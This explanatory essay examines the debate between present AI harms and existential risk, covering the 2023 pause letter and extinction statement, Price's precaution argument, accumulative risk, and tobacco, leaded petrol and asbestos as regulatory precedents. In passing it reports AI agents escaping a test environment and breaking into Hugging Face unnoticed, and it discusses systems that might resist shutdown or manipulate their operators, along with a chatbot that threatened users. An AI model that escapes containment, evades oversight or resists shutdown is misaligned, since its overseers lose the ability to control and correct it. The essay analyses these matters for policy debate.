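# Present harms, future risks and the product-safety analogies used to argue about AI

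## What is the dispute between present harms and future risks of AI?

People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which of its dangers should come first. Some prioritize present harms, the damage that AI products already do, such as discrimination, fraud, false information or injury to users. Others prioritize disasters that more capable systems might cause. The gravest is existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risk is a wider term for possible harm on a very large scale, whether or not humanity survives it.

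The present harms of AI already have victims, while the future risks are scenarios. Crawford and Calo (2016) cited a ProPublica investigation into software that American judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The software wrongly flagged black defendants as likely to reoffend at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Criminals also use AI to generate the voice or face of someone a victim trusts and trick the victim into sending money. In the future, a system that outperforms people at planning and persuasion might pursue a goal its makers never intended and keep them from shutting it down, or a small group might use AI to design a pathogen that kills millions.

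Much of the dispute is about framing. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects what the problem is, who is responsible and what should be done. In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the hacking ability of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) when the agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Some people framed this as an early case of AI escaping human control, which is a reason to slow the building of stronger systems. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell framed it as bad security. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) reports her view that OpenAI's engineers had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had inadvertently left the system a route to the internet. On her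 account, the company is at fault, and the natural remedy is to make companies take more care.

### How the quarrel developed

Crawford and Calo argued in *Nature* in October 2016 that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already at work in hospitals and courtrooms. This was an early and fairly measured version of the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. One of their examples was a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so the training records rarely showed them needing further care, and the model wrongly treated them as low risk. Crawford and Calo objected that there was no agreed method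 for assessing how such systems affect a population over time. They counted thought experiments about superintelligent machines among three valuable but insufficient ways of thinking about AI's effects, and wanted a fourth that studied systems in their social setting.

The dispute reached a much larger public in March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000 people, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They raised concerns from both sides of the dispute, asking whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda and take over people's jobs, and whether to build nonhuman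 minds that might replace humanity. Their first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on whether language models, the systems that generate text in products like ChatGPT, could grow too big.

Those four did not welcome the citation, and within days they published a reply through DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded. They listed three ongoing harms they said the signatories had ignored: the exploitation of workers and mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed the neglect on longtermism, the view that effects on people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions made now. They also objected to phrases such as "powerful digital minds", which they said credit software with agency and so move responsibility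 away from the people who build it. Margaret Mitchell said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (Reuters, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

The charge of ignoring present harms was partly unfair. The signatories had asked for watermarks on synthetic media, which the four critics endorsed, and for institutions to cope with disruption to democracy. The charge was more justified against their main demand, the pause. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the pause did not imply a ban on using systems already on the market, so the products the critics complained about would have stayed there.

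A second text, only one sentence long, followed on 30 May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The company heads' signatures invited suspicion, and the full headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) ended with the question of whether this was a marketing ploy. The statement doesn't mention present harms, but the Center for AI Safety called it crucial in its press release to address the damage people already feel, and the preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023)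 refers to a "broad spectrum" of risks. Volunteers who had helped to draft the statement and collect signatures then defended it in TIME. They wrote that most signatories were academics, and that setting ongoing harms against emerging ones was a "false dichotomy" that made common root causes harder to address. The editors of *Nature* sided with the critics in an editorial that June.

The dispute resurfaced in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction. Ball, a science writer, responded that the dangers urgently needing legislation were fraud, sexual images of children, copyright violation and political deepfakes. Drawing on the science-policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, he argued that claims about existential threats can divert attention from such dangers, whether or not anyone intends it, but he accepted that Coxon and others like him were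 sincere. That autumn, a writer for the newsletter Big Technology went further in their defence, arguing that warnings that lead politicians to call for pauses are poor marketing for companies that need to grow fast. He also thought that nobody could quantify the risk.

In November, Mills (2026) published *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, an interview with Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. Mollick said that people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but complained that it crowds out discussion of everything else, including the damage AI is doing in schools and policies to steer employers toward using AI to assist workers rather than replace them. Someone can hold that view and still take extinction seriously, which was much harder to do on the terms of the 2023 exchange.

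### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

Researchers have often called the two clusters "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that these labels run together four separate dimensions:

- *Capabilities*: does the problem come from the AI systems of today or from much more advanced ones?
- *Impacts*: do the consequences arrive immediately or far in the future?
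- *Certainty*: do researchers understand the problem fairly well, or is it speculative?
- *Extremity*: does the researcher care about harm at every scale, or mainly about harm on a very large one?

Each distinction is a matter of degree, and a problem can be near-term by one and long-term by another. Biased lending software already exists, for instance, but the inequality it produces might last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that the two-way split has led researchers to neglect the lasting effects of present systems.

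The labels also cause people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on superintelligence being close. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret Etzioni and Bostrom's disagreement as being about how important and tractable it was to work on the problem now, which a dispute over when superintelligence would arrive could not settle.

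AI-assisted cyberattack is a good test of the four dimensions. The capabilities it requires mostly exist already, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were 2026 systems, though stronger agents would be able to attack more targets. Some impacts are immediate, as when a hospital loses access to its records, while the political effects of a long blackout might last for years. Certainty falls as the imagined attack grows, because cybercrime is already common but nobody has observed an AI-assisted attack that brings down infrastructure across a continent. In extremity, the harm ranges from one emptied bank account to mass death. Labelling problems as either present harms or future risks would divide this one between the two categories, although some of the same defences, such as quicker repair of software flaws, would help with both.

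The labels for the people in this dispute are also flawed. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, describe the familiar division into two camps, "ethics" and "alignment" (or "safety"), as a caricature. They point out that concern for future generations is itself an ethical position, and that biased policing is a safety issue for the people it affects. "Near-term" can also sound like an accusation of short-sightedness, even though discrimination will continue for the foreseeable future.

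Bristow and colleagues find real disagreements over how likely AI systems are to escape human control and over values. Those who stress future risk tend to focus on the interests of the greatest number, including people not yet born, while those who stress present harms tend to put the worst-off first. But both groups doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously, and they support many of the same policies.

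### What experts worry about

A large survey of specialists gives some idea of how the worries fall in practice. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings and reasons, read those of the others, and may then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts who knew the field spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On the assumption that companies and governments add no new safeguards, five risks came out as most severe:

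| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (deception, weapons design, self-copying and the like) | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems) | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

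The order within this list means very little, since 0.05 points separate the first item from the last. False information, a standard present harm, scores almost as high as the dangerous capabilities people associate with future systems. But experts thought false information considerably less likely than those capabilities to end in catastrophe, as the right-hand column shows.

Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts, whatever their specialism, to pick the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks led with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and deliberate disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6%. Concentration of power is one of the three harms that DAIR had accused the pause campaign of ignoring.

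So the panel's concerns as a whole fall on both sides of the supposed divide between present harms and future risks. It is harder to tell from these totals whether individual experts' concerns do too, because a panel split into two separate camps could also produce a mixed list. The probabilities need more caution than the ranking. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues, and Saeri and colleagues note that domain experts often give much higher odds of extreme outcomes than forecasters with a record of accuracy do. The figures also bear on catastrophic risk but provide almost no evidence about existential risk, because a loss of $100 billion is far less severe than extinction.

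### What product-safety regulation does

Both sides support their case with the history of other dangerous products, and the comparison depends on a few regulatory tools. Makers test their products against a standard before selling them. Some goods, such as medicines and airliners, also need pre-market approval, which means that a regulator must accept the evidence of safety before anyone may sell them. If a defect appears later, the maker recalls the product, by choice or by order, and repairs, replaces or refunds it. Product liability makes the maker pay for injuries that a defective product causes, which gives it a reason to be careful even where no regulator foresaw the defect. After a serious accident, investigators work out what went wrong so that designers and regulators can prevent a repeat. Under pre-market approval, the maker has the burden of proving that the product is safe, whereas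 in a liability case the injured person usually has to prove that it was defective.

AI can be compared to other safety-regulated products because companies supply it to people who cannot inspect it. Experts in the Delphi study judged that users and the general public were most vulnerable to AI's risks, and that developers of general-purpose systems, along with governments and standards bodies, were most responsible for reducing them. Saeri and colleagues see the same division in aviation and pharmaceuticals, where mandatory standards, enforcement and liability require the responsible parties to protect the vulnerable ones. They find such mechanisms "nascent or absent" for AI.

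Both sides of the 2023 dispute had already called for product-safety tools. DAIR said the companies that build and deploy AI products should be responsible for making them safe. The signatories of the pause letter asked for outside audits, certification and liability for harm, and wanted developers to show that advanced systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The two sides differed over when the tools should apply. DAIR was thinking first of products already in use, and the signatories of systems that nobody had yet trained. Liability and accident investigation apply only after an accident, and they work well for harms that recur and leave survivors. Human extinction would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit or investigate, so only tools that act beforehand can help with that risk.

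## Why should harms from products in use come first, and what is the reply?

Critics of the extinction warnings have mostly made their case in opinion pieces and interviews, which leave some of the steps unstated. Put together, the argument for dealing with present harms first has five premises:

1. Researchers and journalists have documented the harms that AI products already do.
2. People can identify the victims of those harms and the makers of the products.
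3. Remedies exist.
4. Attention, money and legislative time are limited.
5. Talk of extinction serves the companies that sell AI.

These five premises are mostly factual. The conclusion also needs a value judgement, for example that lawmakers should prioritize preventing a definite injury to someone alive today over preventing a possible disaster for everyone. Two people could therefore agree on all five premises and still disagree about what to do first.

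### Documented harms, known victims and available remedies

In August 2023, Alex Hanna, the research director of DAIR, and the linguist Emily Bender published *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* in Scientific American. They list many harms, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of wages. They also include the badly paid and often traumatic work of labelling toxic material so that chatbots can avoid producing it. They don't estimate how many people each harm affects, but hardly anyone in the dispute denies that such harms are happening.

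Even supporters of the 2023 extinction statement use such cases. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan's TIME essay defending the statement, describes an American health system's algorithm that was supposed to allocate care according to need. It used past spending as a stand-in for need. Because less money had been spent on black patients, the algorithm underestimated how much care they needed. The essay also describes how the Dutch tax authority, relying on risk profiles created with AI, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and demanded large repayments that pushed them into poverty.

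In the Dutch case, we know who was hurt and which agency did it, so a court or parliament can begin to act. Hanna and Bender also list more diffuse harms. They compare synthetic text to a pollutant that makes trustworthy sources harder to find, and nobody could trace one reader's false belief to one company's chatbot. It is also debatable how much being able to identify victims should matter morally. A disaster that killed most people alive would have victims too, though nobody can name them in advance because they could be almost anyone.

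The claim that remedies exist is true of some harms but premature for others. Once researchers know that the health algorithm uses spending as a measure of need, its makers can have it predict something closer to illness. For surveillance and faked images, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in the magazine Noema, cites the Montreal Declaration on Responsible AI and a set of World Economic Forum recommendations, but these are calls to action that no court enforces. Binding measures can also be short-lived. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

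Richards and colleagues contrast these remedies with work on a superintelligent system's methods of manipulation, which they find intellectually interesting but too far from any concrete rule. Brauner and Chan do propose concrete measures against future risk, such as having governments monitor large uses of computing power. Nobody knows whether these would be enough to prevent a catastrophe. But the lack of a proven remedy doesn't clearly favour waiting, because a danger without one may need research sooner than a danger engineers know how to fix.

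*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the extinction statement, argued that global priorities should be urgent as well as important. It said that if the signatories really thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once. That is a fair test of the executives' consistency, but a problem's urgency depends on how long preparation takes as well as on when the harm will arrive. A common forecast among researchers at the time was that AI would surpass people within about twenty years. Brauner and Chan considered that little time to build international institutions, and noted that climate policy routinely plans over such periods.

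### Is attention to one risk lost to the other?

In their Noema essay, Richards and colleagues argue mainly that governments pass only so many laws a year and academics cannot study every danger at once, so making extinction a global priority must take attention and money from threats to workers' livelihoods and privacy and from biased software. They also claim that prioritizing existential risk may impair work on known risks, but not the reverse.

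Scarcity alone cannot produce that asymmetry, because an hour spent on biased software is also an hour not spent on preventing extinction. Richards and colleagues also need to claim that work on present harms helps against future ones, while work on future harms seldom helps now. They give examples, such as restricting the open release of AI models, which might stop an uncontrollable system from spreading but could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. Yet they accept that some research prompted by existential risk, such as work on detecting manipulative behaviour in AI, would bring benefits soon. So work on either kind of harm seems able to help with the other, and how much it helps depends on the particular measure.

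Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, argue that attention is not always zero-sum, since someone who starts to worry about extinction may also begin to worry about other dangers from AI. They accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing racist and abusive material from training data is a sensible priority for someone worried about discrimination, but it may do nothing about a system that escapes control. Surveys and experiments can measure how far attention shifts, so this part of the dispute is easier to test than most.

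### Does talk of extinction serve the companies?

According to Swoboda and colleagues, a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that doomsday talk fuels a race between countries to develop AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. It also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Hanna and Bender likewise accused company laboratories of using pseudoscientific reports to direct regulators toward imaginary scenarios. Bender repeated the charge to the BBC in May 2026. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies want people to look away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of labour.

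Swoboda and colleagues turned complaints like these into a formal argument. Its first premise attributes four effects to talk of existential risk:

- hype about AI and investment in it increase;
- executives dominate policy discussions while asking to regulate themselves;
- companies steer public discussion toward future risks;
- politicians write laws about future systems.

The second premise is that anything with these effects distracts people from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it was happening, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

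Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the distraction argument was largely unsupported. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they thought the release of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. Executives were prominent in policy discussions, but rich and powerful people usually are, and the paper noted that tobacco and energy executives had typically played risks down. They found little sign that companies consistently steered discussion toward the future. Google, for example, had taken its image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor had signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

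That verdict is reasonable for 2023 and 2024, but it rests on a few examples, and showing that nobody has proved a causal link is weaker than showing that there isn't one. One of the examples could help the critics. Whistleblowers alleged in 2024 that OpenAI's staff agreements stopped employees from warning regulators about safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues take this as evidence that the company wanted to restrict discussion of all harms, but a company might well prefer general talk about the distant future to specific complaints from its own staff. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, although that does not make the reasoning wrong.

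By autumn 2026 it was harder to treat the AI companies as having a single position. KBIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that the head of Anthropic and other chief executives had called for a slowdown. It also reports that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, had co-founded a political fund that campaigns against candidates who favour regulation, and that the head of Nvidia, which makes most of the industry's chips, opposed slowing down. If talk of extinction were simply good for business, Brockman and the head of Nvidia would have little reason to oppose these measures.

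Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* adds that experts with no ties to the companies are as worried as those inside, and that several company heads gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. This is good evidence that they did not invent the danger to sell a product, though they may still gain from the warnings today. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* makes a subtler complaint that could be true even if every warning were honest. It argues that the industry has persuaded the public to treat the people who build AI as the natural authorities on its dangers, while other kinds of experts are heard less.

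A warning can also be sincere and mistaken. Richards and colleagues think that most researchers who raise the alarm want to reduce the risks of AI but have overlooked how their statements affect funding and regulation. On this view, the researchers' belief about superintelligence is wrong and makes good safety policy harder to pass. People who hold this view may still want governments to spend far more on defences against pandemics and large cyberattacks, because AI can make those worse without being superintelligent. Evidence about motives has no bearing on this position, so anyone answering it has to defend the warnings themselves, or at least show that a small chance of their being right is enough to act on.

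### Price's principle: the worse the failure, the lower the bar

The philosopher Huw Price took the second course. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, July 2023) answered the *Nature* editorial, and *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) developed the reply. Price argues that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He objects that the editors dismissed "fearmongering narratives" without the expertise or near-certainty needed to dismiss a risk of extinction, though he does not claim that AI will cause it.

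Price states the principle in words, but a simple formula captures it. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster, *L* the loss if it happens, and *C* the cost of a precaution that would prevent it. Doing nothing costs *p* × *L* on average, and the precaution costs *C* for certain, so the precaution is worth taking when

*p* > *C* / *L*

Suppose a precaution costs $10 million. It is worth taking against a $1 billion accident if the chance of the accident is above 1 in 100, and against a $10 trillion disaster if the chance is above 1 in a million. Someone who puts the chance of each at 1 in 1,000 should therefore take the precaution only against the disaster.

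Price therefore concludes that the two sides do not carry the same burden of proof. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Heather Douglas, an emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart-attack patients because missing a real one is so dangerous, whereas a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price argues that if AI might threaten everyone, the situation resembles the emergency room, and those who want to set the warnings aside need much stronger evidence than those who want to investigate them. He asks whether confident sceptics have realistically estimated the chance that they are wrong.

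His main historical case is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had caused the O-rings, rubber-like seals in the booster rockets, to fail. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the supplier, Thiokol, had warned his managers about the seals six months earlier. The day before the launch, with freezing temperatures forecast, he and his colleagues argued for hours that it was too dangerous to go ahead. Thiokol at first recommended a delay, but NASA officials objected angrily and the company's managers overruled their engineers. NASA's management told the official inquiry that it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches.

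Price concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Boisjoly's team had designed the part that failed, while nobody has yet built the kind of AI that most worries researchers. NASA also had procedures for weighing such a warning, though they failed, whereas Price thought no institution had that job for AI. The difference that matters most to him is the number of lives at stake, seven compared with eight billion.

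He therefore bases an acceptable level of risk on commercial aviation. There are roughly 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one per 10 million flights. He proposes this rate as a very crude upper limit for AI that could threaten the human species. Even a 1 in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people means an average loss of 800 lives. But the aviation rate is a risk per flight, and the comparison doesn't specify the equivalent for AI. The total risk allowed depends greatly on whether the limit applies to each new AI system, to each year, or to the whole development of the technology.

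Price also considers the objection that his principle would forbid almost everything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities count, anyone can block any project by describing a terrible enough outcome. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable in general, and says that in practice people have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the concern. But he thinks it is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities that experts give are very far from tiny. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers that Astral Codex Ten cites, more than half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

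### The probabilities are guesses, and precaution has costs

Critics can reply, as Big Technology does, that expressing a guess as a percentage does not make it a measurement. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* calls for scrutiny of the pathways and assumptions behind such figures. Price's advice to listen to experts is hard to follow because experts disagree so much. Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10% and 50%, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, says he isn't worried. Swoboda and colleagues point out that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong.

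Price replies that NASA had no large statistical trials of frozen O-rings either, and that people who cannot avoid a decision have to work with rough estimates. This is partly persuasive. A sceptic who thinks extinction improbable, but cannot honestly claim to be 99.9999% sure it won't happen, still puts the risk above the example's threshold of 1 in a million. But that threshold applies only to a cheap precaution that works. If the precaution removed only a tenth of the danger, the threshold would rise to 1 in 100,000. If it also cost $100 billion, the threshold would be 1 in 10.

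Some proposed precautions would require great sacrifices. Richards and colleagues ask why anyone who accepts the argument does not want to stop all AI research, outlaw the chips it needs or bomb data centres. They suspect that most AI researchers reject these measures because they regard extinction as a remote possibility. But under the formula, a researcher might also take the risk seriously and still reject them because they would sacrifice too much, or would fail because work would continue in secret. The lost benefits, such as new medicines, count towards *C*. Price's principle therefore supports research, monitoring and testing more strongly than it supports a permanent halt.

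Richards and colleagues also compare the extinction argument to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. This objection works against people who treat extinction as infinitely bad. It is weaker against Price, whose argument needs only a very large finite loss. The objection becomes stronger if *L* includes everyone who might live in the future, as longtermists think it should, because the threshold then falls so low that almost any suspicion would pass it. How much weight to give people who do not yet exist is a question of values, and better forecasts would not settle it.

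There may also be time to wait for better evidence. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so Richards and colleagues expect a series of checkpoints, such as the automation of mining or chip factories, at which people could notice the danger and intervene. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints would work after superintelligence arrives. By definition, such a system would be better than people at planning and persuasion, and it might obtain resources by trading on markets or manipulating its operators. Earlier checkpoints look more useful, provided that someone is watching. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which were far from superintelligent, did so without alerting humans, according to KBIA.

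Even if a precaution passes the threshold, it may not deserve to come first. Richards and colleagues give the example of asteroid strikes, a known existential risk that societies spend relatively little on because other problems seem more pressing. They support some research into extinction from AI and object only to ranking it with pandemics and nuclear war. Price recommends attending to both short-term and long-term risks, so the two positions are closer than their titles suggest. They still disagree about how probable the disaster is, and about how much good the next million dollars or the next law would do against each kind of risk.

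### Are the two sets of risks connected?

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, propose borrowing the methods businesses routinely use for this kind of choice. They plot risks on a grid by likelihood and impact. They place discrimination at extremely high likelihood and lower impact, and runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, but stress that these placements are only illustrative. A chemical company, they say, has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for a future in which its carbon-intensive business may no longer be viable, and competent managers would plan for both. Taking a risk seriously need not mean acting on it at once. A company can tolerate a risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. Exaggerating a danger can lead to a response that does more harm than the danger itself.

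Some critics would refuse to fill in the grid. Sætra and Danaher recognize that choosing which risks to measure is political, and that some people see talk of existential risk as a way for powerful latecomers to take over a field others built. Bender has said that those who warn of extinction are "not natural allies" of people working on present harms. A shared method won't make people who suspect each other's motives trust each other, even if it can settle their disagreements about probabilities.

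Brauner and Chan look for common causes instead. They argue that developers do not know how to build AI that reliably does what they intend, and that competition pushes organizations to deploy it before checking it properly. The health algorithm is an example of the first problem, and Microsoft's hurried release of a Bing chatbot that threatened and insulted users is one of the second. They expect both problems to become more dangerous as systems grow more capable and gain control over factories, management and weapons. Besides monitoring computing power, they recommend independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on social effects.

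The common cause is clearer in some cases than in others. The health algorithm pursued a badly chosen target, which is also what researchers fear from a much more powerful system. The Dutch scandal owed at least as much to officials who acted on the risk profiles as to the AI, and better AI would not by itself have given the families a fair hearing. Brauner and Chan accept that work on ongoing harms sometimes differs from work on extinction. The remedies for the two overlap most in outside audits, before or after release, because an auditor could test a system for both racial bias and attempts to evade human control.

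Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, draws the closest connection between present harms and future risks. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system abruptly destroys or disempowers humanity, with what she calls accumulative risk, which doesn't require superintelligence. Many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares the process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total effect may be irreversible.

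Her main illustration is set in 2040. Faked videos and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, insecure household devices let criminals into critical networks, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on what is happening or whom to follow. Governments preoccupied with unrest at home fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. In an earlier, healthier world, the same blackout might have caused severe but temporary harm.

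Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that rapidly became global. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but it is poor evidence for the irreversible part of her hypothesis, because most of the institutions it disrupted recovered. The 2040 scenario is a thought experiment with no probability attached, and she calls for simulations and for monitoring that could reveal when societies are approaching a dangerous threshold. Until that work is done, accumulative risk is as speculative as the decisive kind, although several of its elements are already visible.

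If Kasirzadeh is right, Price's principle applies to present harms as well. The possible loss from mass surveillance or automated disinformation would include a share of the loss from a global collapse, which makes acting against them easier to justify. That gives people who care mainly about existential risk a reason to support work they might otherwise leave to others. But the argument covers only some present harms, since, as Kasirzadeh notes, not all social risks have existential implications. A wrongful arrest or the theft of a week's wages probably doesn't bring civilization closer to collapse, but Hanna and Bender would still want to prevent it for the sake of the person harmed.

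## What are tobacco, leaded petrol and asbestos cited to show?

Tobacco, leaded petrol and asbestos all injured people slowly, and their makers disputed or hid the evidence for decades. Critics of the AI companies cite such products to show that businesses have kept selling things they had good reason to think were hurting people. People who fear extinction from AI cite some of the same history because scientists gave early warnings and hardly anyone with power acted on them.

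### Three slow hazards

In 1939 the surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey published a paper linking smoking to lung cancer. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* confirmed the link in 1950. *Reader's Digest* brought the news to the public in 1952, and demand for cigarettes fell. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to decide what to do. In 1954 the industry published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to put people's health before every other business consideration.

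The companies also set up a committee to pay for research. According to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), lawyers usually chose the projects and refused any proposal that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. They preferred basic research on cancer and studies of other possible causes of lung disease, such as keeping pet birds. By 1986 the committee had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers, although the companies had privately accepted the link between smoking and cancer in the 1950s. The Royal College of Physicians in London reported on the dangers of smoking in 1962 and the US Surgeon General did so in 1964. Congress required warning labels on cigarette packs in 1965.

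General Motors received warnings about leaded petrol before it went on sale in February 1923. Its researchers had discovered in December 1921 that tetraethyl lead, a lead compound, stopped fuel from igniting too early in the engine. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, describes how scientists at MIT, Harvard and Yale warned the company about the compound, and how the US Public Health Service asked whether it might be a serious menace to public health. Thomas Midgley, who led the research, replied that the company had considered the problem very seriously but had no experimental data. Midgley had lead poisoning himself in 1922, according to *Ten myths about leaded gasoline*.

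In October 1924, workers making the additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey became violently insane, and five died within a week. Midgley poured the additive over his hands in front of reporters and blamed the workers for not following instructions. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales. But General Motors had already arranged for the US Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust on animals, under a contract that let the company control the results and when they were released. Four days after the story broke, the Bureau reported that the danger of lead building up in the streets was "seemingly remote". Public health scientists, including Alice Hamilton of Harvard, objected that the Bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust accumulate.

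At a government conference in May 1925, the companies argued that they had no substitute for lead, although their own researchers had found several. The Public Health Service concluded in 1926 that leaded petrol posed no immediate threat to the public, and within a few years nearly all American petrol contained lead. A court upheld the federal ban in 1976, American filling stations had stopped selling leaded petrol by 1986, and Europe had banned it by 2000. Type Investigations (2000) reports that Americans' average blood lead level fell by more than 75%. It also cites a 1985 government estimate that lead-related heart disease killed as many as 5,000 Americans a year before the phase-out.

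In 1918 doctors described changes in the X-rays of 15 people exposed to asbestos, and American and Canadian insurers soon refused to cover asbestos workers, according to *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States*. From the 1940s a growing number of studies linked asbestos to cancer. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) says manufacturers concealed and obscured research on the harm for decades. *Asbestos and disease* (Järvholm and Burdorf, 2024) dates the first bans to the early 1970s and more general ones to the 1980s and after. New Zealand did not ban asbestos until 2016, although a government bulletin there had mentioned the lung disease asbestosis in 1936, before the country had an asbestos industry.

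| Product | First credible warning | Makers' response | Lasting rule on the product | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 1939: paper on smoking and lung cancer | Funded research that prolonged doubt | 1965: US warning labels | 26 |
| Leaded petrol | 1922: letters from scientists and the US Public Health Service | Controlled safety tests and denied having substitutes | 1976: court upholds US ban | 54 |
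| Asbestos | 1918: X-ray findings | Concealed research | Early 1970s: first bans | More than 50 |

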